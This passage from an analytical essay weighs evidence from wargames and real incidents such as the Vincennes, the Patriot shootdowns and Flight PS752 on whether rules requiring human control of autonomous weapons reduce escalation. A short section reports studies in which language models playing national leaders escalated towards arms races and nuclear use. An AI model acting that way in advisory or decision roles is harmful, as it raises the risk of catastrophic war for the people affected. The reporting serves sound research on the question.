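According to Sauer, a show of resolve with automatic weapons caused inadvertent escalation in a RAND wargame. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the RAND report on the game, draws on that game alone, and its summary makes a weaker claim than Sauer does. The summary lists as separate findings that players changed the autonomy settings of their systems to signal resolve and that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but it does not say that the signalling caused the escalation.

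A turn-by-turn account of a wargame, published by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation in December 2020, casts doubt on such a link. In the game, China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous systems, and China set out to impose its will on the region. The table lists the main steps. Its last column gives an inference about a rule that would require a person to approve attacks, except in defence against incoming missiles.

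| Step in the game | Would the rule have changed it? |
|---|---|
| Japanese and American warships exercise near the Senkaku Islands with missile defences on full automatic. China watches and does nothing. | No, because of the exemption |
| On the advice of its AI, China sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans see no point in it, and it fails. | No, because the software only gave advice |
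| China turns to unrestricted submarine warfare and sinks an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. | Only if a weapon chose the target and an officer would have refused |
| China shoots down uncrewed aircraft that are hunting its submarines. | Only on the same condition |
| Japan and the United States decide that this is unacceptable and sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. | No, because the two governments chose to do it |
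| China fires missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which suffer casualties and withdraw. | No, because this was deliberate retaliation |

The automatic defences drew no reaction. The crisis grew later, when the Chinese players attacked uncrewed ships and aircraft, perhaps because they thought attacks that killed nobody carried little risk. Their opponents saw the attacks differently, which made the escalation inadvertent. A Chinese officer reviewing each shot would probably have approved it, since he would have shared his government's view of what a drone was worth. No step clearly depended on machine speed either, so it is hard to say which one led to RAND's finding about speed.

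According to the Foundation, RAND drew the broader lesson from the game that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines are in the line of fire than when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. The Chinese side fit the second description, while the American and Japanese forces mostly fit the first. The lesson is plausible and favours human control, but China was also the side trying to change the status quo, and a single game cannot separate the effect of its machines from the effect of its aims. The Foundation also notes, as a drawback, that the more cautious side left China to choose when to escalate.

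The game does not support the idea that automation makes a threat more believable, since the Chinese players were unmoved. There is some evidence for it elsewhere. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. In survey experiments that Schwartz and Horowitz released in 2025, British MPs and members of the public considered a crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia. Threats to use an automated nuclear launch system could be more credible than threats that left the launch to people. However, the researchers told respondents about the automation, whereas Arden cannot see how Belmar has set its shore battery.

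### Choosing a fire setting and answering for a misfire

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) studied a choice much closer to the one a human-control rule would regulate. They divided 107 experts with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds into 21 teams, which advised the American president in a fictional crisis set in 2026. A US carrier strike group near the Taiwan Strait faced a large number of small vessels from China's maritime militia. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. China had also been sending more and larger groups of aircraft into Taiwan's air defence zone, according to briefing slides for what appears to be the same game from the Hoover Institution (2023), a research centre at Stanford University.

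In the first move, each team recommended rules of engagement, including a setting for a new AI-enabled weapon. Under the three possible settings, the software chose targets and fired, the software chose targets and a person fired, or a person did both. The researchers randomly varied whether they told teams that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that the crew had received much or little training on it. Neither condition had a statistically significant effect on the teams' recommendations, although there was weak evidence that accuracy mattered.

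With 21 teams, only a very large effect would have been statistically significant. Even if two of ten teams with the inaccurate weapon (20 per cent) and seven of eleven with the accurate one (64 per cent) had chosen automatic fire, a standard exact test would have given a *p*-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result therefore doesn't show that experts ignore accuracy when they decide how much to delegate. The published text also doesn't report how many human teams chose each setting, so readers can't tell how many a rule against automatic fire would have constrained.

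In the second move, the scenario had the president set the weapon to automatic fire regardless of the team's advice, and the weapon misfired and killed members of the Chinese militia. The researchers then randomly assigned teams to face a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo, and this did significantly change their responses. The result suggests that what governments do after an accident can influence whether the crisis grows. The CCW text would help little at that stage, because it does not require a state to explain an accident to its opponent.

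Teams were also more likely to act aggressively in the second move if they had done so in the first. The chance was about 90 per cent after an aggressive first move and 67 per cent after a restrained one, although the margins of error overlap. These figures don't show the effect of human control, because the researchers classed all three settings for the weapon as aggressive, including the one in which a person chose the target and fired. They used these scores only to compare human teams with simulated ones, and the classification matters less for that comparison.

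Every team had to deal with the misfire, so there was no comparison group without an accident, and none in which a sailor had made the mistake. The players were also on the side that had fired. They could apologise, reinforce or attack, but China's response to the deaths of its people was scripted. The game therefore shows how a government might handle its own accident, but not whether the other government would retaliate, which matters more for escalation.

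This seems to be the game that *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas) dates to between August 2023 and November 2024. Hoover ran a related game in the autumn of 2025, and the journalist Joshua Keating took part. He describes it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). Political staffers and China specialists in Washington played the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission. A Chinese commander asked them for permission to switch on an AI system that would coordinate the defences of all the ships in the region. The system had been 95 per cent accurate in tests. If that means one wrong judgement in twenty, and the errors are independent, a system that assesses fourteen contacts has about a 51 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong.

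All the groups required a person's final order before the system could fire, and they kept this rule however dangerous the crisis became. A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned and killed American service members anyway. American politicians called for revenge, and the United States came close to announcing an alliance with Taiwan.

The players' choice is evidence that a human-control rule would not have a large effect, because these groups would have complied without one. But they were Americans in a conference room imagining what Chinese generals would do, and an admiral who expects to lose ships may choose differently. The malfunction was scripted, so it is not evidence that such failures are likely. It does illustrate a gap in any rule that only requires approval, because faulty software can fire without it. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official whom Keating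 interviewed, said that human control means, at a minimum, that a system does not exceed the authority given to it. Engineers would have to guarantee that, but CCW states dropped the requirement for reliable weapons from their text in September 2026.

### Uncertainty about an opponent's machines

In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ran two crisis games as a randomised trial. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes how 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, made decisions for Green State. Purple State, Green's nuclear-armed rival, had a maritime dispute with Orange State, Green's small ally. Purple's moves followed a script that escalated in every round, whatever the players did.

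The CSIS trial tested whether uncertainty about an opponent's AI affects strategy. The opponent, Purple, behaved identically for all players. One group received an estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and decision-making, while the other knew that Purple used AI but not how or how much. CSIS reports that varying levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy, but that wording is misleading because no group faced an opponent with less AI or none.

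In the first round, players chose three responses each from a menu of 24. Players who knew Purple's capabilities did not differ significantly from those who did not in the kinds of response they chose or in how forceful these were on average. However, players who knew the capabilities chose the mildest signals ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Players who did not know them preferred medium-strength moves that would test Purple's reactions. These moves made up 60 per cent of their choices, compared with 36 per cent of the other group's.

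Purple then fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base, killing about 20 of Orange's personnel and four of Green's advisers. Players had to decide which part of Purple's military network to attack. Those who knew about Purple's AI discussed striking the systems that supported its decisions, to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. They wanted to impose by force the same delay that a human-control rule would provide. Players who did not know about the AI leaned towards hitting Purple's weapons. Some players also worried that cutting communications would leave Purple's software giving advice based on old data. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups in their choice of target or their rating of the risk of nuclear war.

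One comparison did produce a significant result. After Purple struck across the whole region in the third round, including at Green's early-warning radars, players who did not know how Purple used AI chose a stronger conventional response, arguing that hitting hard would stop the war from growing. CSIS sees a possible new route to inadvertent escalation, in which a state tests its rival's systems because it does not understand them.

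This evidence is tentative. CSIS compared the groups in at least six ways, and six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold have about a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. Players in the same group also talked to each other, so the 29 players' opinions were not independent. The AI in the scenario was used throughout Purple's government, whereas rules on autonomous weapons would affect only a small part of it.

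If the finding holds, it may limit what a human-control rule could achieve when the other side cannot verify compliance. Arden's navy might keep an officer beside every gun, but if Belmar's commanders cannot tell, they are in the same position as the players who chose the stronger response. A weaker rule that required states to disclose how their weapons operate might calm a crisis more than a strict rule that nobody can check. CSIS's players would probably agree, since those who lacked information said that a mutual understanding of both sides' AI would make the situation more stable.

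### Responses to the loss of a drone

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play through crises in which the opponent shot down either a drone or an aircraft with people on board. Players who lost a drone responded with more restraint, and he checked this result with a survey experiment. Because the crises differed only in which aircraft was shot down, they give better evidence that uncrewed losses make retaliation milder than RAND's single game does.

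The findings of the two games are still compatible. A government may respond mildly each time it loses a drone, and the mild response may encourage its opponent to shoot down more. In RAND's game, the losses accumulated until Japan and the United States sank a crewed submarine. Lin-Greenberg's design measures how players react to one incident, but not whether their reaction encourages the opponent to cause another.

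Neither result directly concerns human control. Lin-Greenberg varied whether anyone was aboard the target, not whether a person or a machine had decided to fire at it. His finding still helps show which shots a rule should cover. If governments retaliate mainly when crews are killed, requiring a person to approve fire at crewed ships and aircraft would address the most dangerous mistakes, while allowing automatic fire at drones would carry little risk of escalation. The exception is a drone like Belmar's in the strait, whose owner depends on it for warning of an attack.

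A tabletop exercise by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) came closer to testing rules. In its scenario, a crisis set about six years in the future, the United States sends a carrier group to help the Philippines against Chinese incursions in the South China Sea (Breaking Defense, 2024). Both sides have large forces of uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and small submarines, some run by AI and others controlled remotely. According to the article, remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the link works. A remote operator may therefore not recognise a false alarm.

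CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) used the exercise to assess possible confidence-building measures, such as agreed radio frequencies for communication between crewed and uncrewed ships. According to the report, these measures would be most useful in normal times, and one or both sides may set them aside in a full crisis because uncrewed systems are a convenient way to act without risking lives. It describes these systems as a stabilising "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, between doing nothing and attacking people.

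This result is also a problem for rules on human control. If a government values its drones in a crisis because it can use them, lose them and shoot at them with little consequence, it will resist any limit on them when the limit would matter most. However, the measures in the exercise were voluntary rules of behaviour that either side could suspend. A treaty that states had built into the design of their weapons would be harder to abandon quickly. One exercise is also little evidence of how often governments would abandon such a treaty.

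### Language models as players

Some studies have language models play the leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that models acting on their own tended towards arms races and escalation. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against each other in 21 games. According to Panda and Reddie, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one side threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) cautions that the scenarios were extreme, with the regimes often facing a first strike or annihilation.

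Panda and Reddie suspect that the models' behavior reflects their training data. Books on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and few authors explain how to accept defeat. Whatever the cause, such games provide data about language models and hardly any about people.

Lamparth and colleagues gave the same crisis to two OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 did so for only eight. GPT-3.5 also set the weapon to fire automatically more often than GPT-4, by about 19 percentage points. Describing all the simulated players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A government that asked such a model for advice would therefore get a different answer on human control depending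 on which model it used.

These studies give reason for caution about letting AI make or recommend decisions on war, but they do not test a rule on autonomous weapons. Such a rule would not cover a model that only advises a president.

### The missing experiment

These games varied what players knew about a weapon and about the enemy, and what they had lost. To find out whether a human-control rule reduces escalation, researchers would have to vary the rule. In such an experiment, two teams, called Arden and Belmar, would play four versions of the same crisis against each other. The rule would require a person to approve every attack except those on incoming munitions.

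| Version | What researchers would learn |
|---|---|
| No rule | How often the crisis escalates anyway |
| Rule for Arden only | Whether Arden becomes safer by acting alone, or Belmar takes advantage of its slower forces |
| Rule for Belmar only | Whether the answer changes when the state with less warning time has to wait |
| Rule for both | Whether a treaty adds anything to one state's restraint |

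Some games in each version should contain a false alarm and others a real surprise attack. With false alarms alone, a player who never fired would get a perfect score. The real attacks would show how many ships players lose because of the delay, and whether the fear of losing them makes players strike first. Researchers could also tell half the pairs that inspectors had confirmed that the other side was complying, to see whether the rule works when nobody can check it.

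An ordinary tabletop game is too slow for this. Keating's group had a tense discussion before it chose a setting, whereas an officer on a frigate may have thirty seconds. Players would have to choose their settings in advance and let software work out the first exchange of fire, with a time limit for anyone who had to approve a shot. Designers have some experience including autonomous weapons in games. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, RAND, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles, although its purpose was to study how well the vehicles would fight.

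The larger obstacle is the number of games and players needed. Suppose that 40 per cent of crises escalate without the rule and 20 per cent with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers need about 82 games of each of the four versions, or 328 in all. With five experts on each side, that makes 3,280 players, about thirty times as many as Lamparth and colleagues recruited. Halving the risk of escalation would be a remarkable success for any treaty, and detecting a smaller effect would take even more games. Using one player per side would reduce the total to 656 players, but it would remove the arguments within a team that might stop a bad decision. Language models could play thousands of games in a day, but the results would show how language models behave rather than how people do.

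Even the full experiment would leave out how often real sensors raise false alarms, so it could measure how people handle a crisis but not how often crises would occur. A small change to Hoover's script could provide part of the answer with much less effort. The players would command the side whose people had died. Half of the teams would learn that the other navy's software had fired by mistake, and half that a sailor had. If both groups retaliated equally often, any benefit from keeping a person in charge of the gun would have to come from preventing such mistakes, because it would not make them easier to forgive.

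## Accidents and near misses with automated weapons

In real accidents, unlike in wargames, officers believe that their own lives or their country's survival depend on what they decide. But nobody can rerun an accident with a different person at the console, or with no one there. For each incident, it matters whether a person involved in the decision prevented or caused the error, and whether the error led to escalation.

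In the older incidents, software found, tracked or labelled a target, and a person usually decided whether to fire. These incidents are therefore much better evidence of how people perform when they control automated systems, as rules on human control would require, than of what weapons would do without human control.

### Two Soviet decisions in September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. The computer gave the alarm the highest reliability rating, and readings from other satellites agreed. In a case study, the London research institute Chatham House puts the time available for checks at 8 to 15 minutes. Petrov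 reported a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds were even.

His reasons came mostly from outside the satellite data. No radar or telescope had confirmed the launches, and he thought it absurd to start a nuclear war with five missiles from one base. He had spent several weeks debugging the main computer and knew its weaknesses. Even the high rating made him suspicious, because the system should not have been able to produce it under those conditions. He was there by chance, covering for a sick colleague.

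Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, conclude that the false alarm probably occurred because the satellite, an American missile field in Montana and the sun had lined up, and high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensors. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle, giving the system the independent check that Petrov had supplied from his own knowledge.

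Popular accounts sometimes merge the alarm with Able Archer, a NATO exercise held more than a month later, in November. They also tend to exaggerate what Petrov prevented. At least three levels of command stood above his centre, and the computer may have sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically. Soviet plans at the time called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil before retaliating, so the worst likely result of a wrong report was a preliminary command to ready the forces. Petrov did catch the machine's error, but several other people could have caught it after him, and no weapon would have fired by itself.

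Earlier that month, the same air defence forces had made a fatal mistake with far less automation. On 1 September a Korean airliner strayed over the Soviet Union after its crew made an error with the autopilot. According to Chatham House, ground controllers had been tracking an American reconnaissance aircraft and confused the two when their paths crossed on radar. A fighter pilot followed the airliner and reported its flashing lights, but nobody on the ground questioned the identification. The pilot received the order to fire, and all 269 people on board the airliner died. Having a person with the target in view did not prevent the error. President Reagan called it a massacre, but the United States did not respond with force.

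### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system could track many targets at once, but the captain, William Rogers, gave the order to fire. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in an assessment included in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data. People had to identify the aircraft, and Rogers had less than five minutes to do it, during a gun battle with Iranian speedboats.

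His crew made several mistakes. An operator linked a military transponder signal to the airliner, although the signal most likely came from a fighter on the ground. A sailor looked for the flight in the timetable and missed it, partly because it had left 27 minutes late. The crew then reported that the aircraft was descending as if to attack, although the ship's radar showed it climbing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the head of the inquiry thought stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role.

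The Aegis computer also contributed to the mistake. In *The Fog of War*, a history by the director of the US Navy's history office, Cox (2018) explains that the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American jet that was descending towards a carrier far away. When Rogers asked about the old number, he received correct information about the jet rather than the airliner. Three other members of the watch also believed that the airliner was descending, but Crowe could not establish that they had concluded this independently. He suggested that the display show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

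Another captain had identified the aircraft correctly. Commander David Carlson, on the frigate Sides, noticed that it was climbing steadily and emitting none of the signals of a fighter. He aimed his missile radar at it, which would normally make a military pilot react, and saw no reaction. But he assumed that the Aegis cruiser had a better picture than he did, Cox writes, so he kept his assessment to himself. His deference to Aegis, which his own ship didn't carry, meant that a correct human judgement went unused.

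Rogers also had reason to fear waiting. In May 1987 the frigate Stark had not fired on an approaching Iraqi jet, whose missiles killed 37 of the crew. Commanders in the Gulf then received clearer rules, under which they did not have to be shot at before responding. A person deciding whether to fire weighs the harm of firing by mistake against the harm of waiting too long, and the navy had recently seen the second kind of harm on the Stark.

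The official account of the wider incident is open to some doubt. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because he believed it had started the fight on the surface. Cox writes that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters against standing orders, and that Crowe later admitted he had been wrong to say the ship was in international waters.

That August, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the United States had apologised and said it would offer compensation, while Iran accused it of shooting down the airliner deliberately. Iran did not retaliate openly, and about two weeks after the shootdown it accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think the loss of the airliner helped persuade Iranian leaders that the United States was about to join the war on Iraq's side. If they are right, mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack made Iran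 more willing to stop fighting, which is the opposite of what the escalation argument predicts.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and colleagues write that in both cases people kept the final authority to fire but trusted incorrect information from their automated radar systems. Army investigators found automation bias throughout the Patriot force, which had a culture of "trusting the system without question". In some accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown, the crew only made its launchers ready, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired. If so, the crew did not knowingly approve the shot.

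A British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot software had classified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet's identification equipment was not working, and the battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, which made it harder to check with other units. The crew had about a minute to decide. The board concluded that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Delay alone might therefore have prevented the error, as in the earlier model, though if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

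The crews' trust was also poorly suited to a campaign in which friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software mistook one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile, and every flight passed within range of a battery, it would produce 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, so 82 per cent of its missile alarms would be wrong. The error rate is invented, and many flights never came near a Patriot, but the example shows how a system that identifies 99.9 per cent of aircraft correctly can still be wrong in most of its missile alarms.

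Experiments outside the armed forces have also found that people rely too much on automation. Horowitz and colleagues describe flight simulations in which people using very good but imperfect automation missed problems it had not flagged and followed its wrong advice even when this contradicted their training. But other experiments found that after seeing both make mistakes, people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster. An air-defence crew that has just heard about a friendly-fire incident may therefore trust its system too little. Patriot crews now train on scenarios like those of 2003, though that doesn't show how well they would judge a new kind of error.

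The aircraft belonged to allies, so nobody considered retaliating. The shootdowns are good evidence about automation bias and none at all about escalation.

### A drone and an airliner over Iran

Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone on 20 June 2019. The attack was deliberate, but it shows how governments react when they lose a machine. Iran said that the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. The Iranian general Amir Ali Hajizadeh said that an American patrol aircraft with about 35 people on board had been flying nearby and that his forces had chosen not to attack it. If that is true, the people who decided to fire understood that killing a crew would be a more serious escalation than destroying a drone.

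President Trump, who called off a retaliatory strike, said publicly that he found it hard to believe the shot was intentional and that somebody "loose and stupid" might have fired it. Whether or not he believed this, blaming an individual gave both governments a way to back down. The United States imposed further sanctions and reportedly carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers.

People controlled the Global Hawk remotely, so people decided how to respond. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, Scharre (2024) uses the incident to warn that a future drone might have instructions to fire back, and could then escalate an incident without anyone deciding to. He makes the same point about a Reaper drone that crashed in the Black Sea in March 2023 after a Russian fighter interfered with it. The scenario is plausible, but the Global Hawk was unarmed and could not have fired back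 whatever its software.

Less than seven months later, an Iranian air-defence crew made the kind of mistake that human control is supposed to prevent. On 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and expected a counterattack, but left its airspace open. A few hours later, the crew, operating a short-range missile system near Tehran, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people on board.

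According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the error began when the crew moved the system and failed to realign its radar correctly, leaving it 107 degrees out. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator reported a target but could not reach his command, and fired without the clearance his orders required. Hajizadeh said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

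The operator in this case needed human approval to fire, but he fired without it when the communications link failed and he thought he was under attack. Outsiders had little access to the Iranian inquiry, and the government had a reason to blame a single crew. A Canadian forensic team later found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but held senior officials responsible for leaving the airspace open.

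Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting it. The confrontation with the United States did not escalate as a result, perhaps because Iran had not hit American forces or territory. Most of the victims were Iranian or Canadian, and the two governments took their disputes over the case to courts and negotiators.

### India's missile in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile, apparently a BrahMos without a live warhead, flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, more than 100 kilometres from the border. Nobody died. The missile steered itself but did not search for a target, so it was not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. India first blamed the accidental launch on a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. An air force inquiry then found that three officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed them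 in August.

Pakistan's air force tracked the missile for several minutes and did not fire back. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile for a retaliatory strike but held off because something about the launch seemed wrong. Unlike Petrov, who faced a false alarm, the Pakistani officers had to recognise that a real missile was not an attack. It helped that there was only one missile and that it did not explode.

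India acknowledged the accident only two days later, although the two countries had a military hotline. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately and demanded a joint investigation. India refused, and the matter ended there. This restraint is impressive for two nuclear powers with a history of war, but it might have been harder to maintain if the missile had hit a city or had come during a crisis like the one between them in 2019.

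### How people performed

The table sets the incidents side by side. It leaves out the Korean airliner, because its destruction involved little automation beyond the radar tracks.

| Incident | Degree of automation | Time available | What people did | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | Computers detected and rated the attack; people controlled any response | 8 to 15 minutes | Recognised the false alarm | No military response; secret until the 1990s |
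| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis tracked the aircraft; the crew identified it and fired | Under 5 minutes | Misread mostly accurate data | 290 dead; no open retaliation |
| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | Software classified the targets; people held authority to fire | About 1 minute for the Tornado | Trusted wrong classifications | 3 allied aircrew dead |
| Global Hawk, 2019 | Remotely piloted drone; a crew fired the missile | Not public | Fired deliberately | Sanctions; the United States cancelled a strike |
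| Flight PS752, 2020 | Radar tracked the aircraft; an operator fired | 10 seconds, according to Iran | Misaligned the radar, then fired without clearance | 176 dead; Iran admitted the error after three days |
| Indian missile, 2022 | The missile steered itself after launch | Several minutes for Pakistan | Indian personnel caused the launch; Pakistan held fire | Protests; India dismissed three officers |

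People did not reliably prevent errors. Those who had more time mostly did better. Petrov had minutes, while the Iranian operator had ten seconds. But the controllers who ordered the attack on the Korean airliner had tracked it for a long time. Petrov and Carlson both had information that did not come from the system in question, while the Vincennes and Patriot crews relied heavily on their interpretation of one system's output. This fits the theoretical argument that a second source of data may matter more than a second person, though a handful of cases can't prove it.

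Two of the human errors happened before anyone had to decide whether to shoot. The Iranian crew set up its radar wrongly, and the Indian officers mishandled a missile they did not intend to launch. Training, testing and safe design might prevent errors like these, but requiring a person to approve each attack would not.

People did much better at deciding how to respond afterwards. Pakistan did not fire back at India, Trump cancelled his strike, and Iran did not send its navy after the Vincennes. People made all of these decisions, over minutes, hours or days, and an automatic battery like Belmar's would leave no time for such restraint. Any case for human control in the accident record rests more on this restraint than on people's skill at recognising targets.

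The governments had other reasons to hold back, which weakens that reading. Iran was exhausted by eight years of war with Iraq, and India's missile did little damage. They might have shown the same restraint if software had fired the first shot, but it is impossible to tell from these cases because a person fired the first shot in nearly all of them.

### Autonomous attacks in Ukraine and elsewhere

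Scharre writes that at least 30 countries operate air and missile defences or vehicle protection systems with autonomous modes. There is much less evidence about weapons that search for and attack targets independently.

Some of the confusion in reports from Ukraine comes from terminal guidance, a feature of drones that both sides were using by 2025. The pilot picks a vehicle on the screen, and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the link. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon as defined here, because a person has chosen the target, but it looks the same as one to the people under attack.

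There are also claims that some drones choose their own targets. The Ukrainian company Saker said in 2023 that its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale, though Scharre notes that nobody had independently verified this. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, as able to search for and select targets using artificial intelligence. These claims came from a company selling the drone and from Russia's enemy in the war, and neither shows how often such a drone has attacked a target that no person had picked.

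In the 2026 opinion article *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, goes further and writes that autonomous weapons cause casualties in Ukraine every day. He may be right, especially if he counts terminal guidance, but he does not describe any particular attack or explain how he knows. Weapons with the necessary functions have reached the front, but the number of attacks in which software chose the target is not public, and possibly nobody knows it.

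The best-known claim from elsewhere is also unproven. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces on one side had hunted retreating fighters in 2020 with drones and other weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2, which the panel called a lethal autonomous weapon. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had attacked anyone in its autonomous mode.

No public evidence links an escalation, in Ukraine or elsewhere, to a weapon choosing its own target. Operation Spiderweb came closer than any other attack in the war in Ukraine to the nuclear dangers described earlier. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service used drones hidden in lorries to attack Russian bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons, at airfields deep inside Russia. The service said that when some drones lost their signal, artificial intelligence helped them continue along planned routes towards designated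 targets. Russia launched heavy air attacks on Ukrainian cities in the following days and described them as a response. But Ukrainian officials had chosen the bombers as targets many months earlier. That choice made the operation risky, and a rule requiring human control would have allowed it.

Unclear intentions can also worry states outside the war. In September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, where Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate, while Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland. Drones of this type usually follow programmed routes, and jamming can send them off course, so outsiders could not easily rule out either explanation. Poland asked its allies for consultations, and NATO strengthened its air defences in the east. The escalation was modest, and there is no sign that it depended on software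 selecting a target.

The absence of a traced case in Ukraine is only slightly reassuring. The arguments about accidental war concern two armed forces that are facing each other but have not started shooting. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war, so an autonomous weapon could not push them from crisis into war. A mistaken strike would also be hard to notice among thousands of deliberate ones each week.

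### What the accident record leaves out

The incidents above are not a fair sample. An airliner crash becomes widely known, but when an operator notices a false track and does nothing, the only record may be a line in a logbook. If crews recognised 99 of every 100 false alarms and only the failures became public, human control would appear to fail every time. The opposite bias is also possible, since armed forces may publicise cases in which an officer prevented an accident and hide those in which a machine did.

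Nuclear near misses are especially hard to count. The Soviet alarm of 1983 became public only in the 1990s. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs a set of American false alarms from documents that were still secret when the political scientist Scott Sagan wrote his well-known study of nuclear accidents. It finds that the accounts still differ in places. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) describes the decades since 1945 as punctuated by "disturbing close calls", and no one can know how many more are in the archives. Anyone who studies the subject also lives in a world where no false alarm has led to a nuclear war, however likely that once was.

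The number of cases is also too small to estimate a risk. Excluding the shootdowns of allied aircraft and the deliberate attack on the Global Hawk, the table has four accidents, none of which led to war. If each had carried a 1 per cent chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all four would have been about 96 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it would still have been about 66 per cent. The record is compatible with both levels of risk, although a government would plan very differently for each. People outside the armed forces also don't know how many hours automatic defences have been switched on near an opponent, so they cannot calculate an accident rate.

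Above all, none of the four accidents involved two automated forces fighting each other. The airliners were unarmed, the missiles reported to Petrov did not exist, and India's accident involved a single missile. Perhaps the closest case happened in Iraq on 24 March 2003, the day after a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado. Another Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. Alerted by the aircraft's warning equipment, the pilot mistook the radar for an enemy's and fired a missile that damaged it. Nobody was hurt. The pilot and the battery crew shared commanders who could stop the exchange, which two opposing navies would not.

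## The historical record of humanitarian rules and escalation

Navies used weapons that fire without a human decision long before such weapons had software. A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, whoever owns the ship. In 1907 governments agreed on a convention to limit these mines, mainly to protect neutral shipping, and two world wars tested it. Rules on submarines and on the bombing of cities date from the same period. People aimed the torpedoes and bombs, so these cases resemble autonomous weapons less than mines do, but it is easier to trace how breaking a rule affected the course of the war.

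A humanitarian rule could keep a war from spreading in two ways. If it stops belligerents from killing the citizens of neutral countries, those countries have less reason to join in (the third-state mechanism). The rule may also work through reciprocity, when each side respects a limit as long as its opponent does. But a breach by one side, even an accidental one, may then release the other from the limit.

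### The one-hour rule for drifting mines

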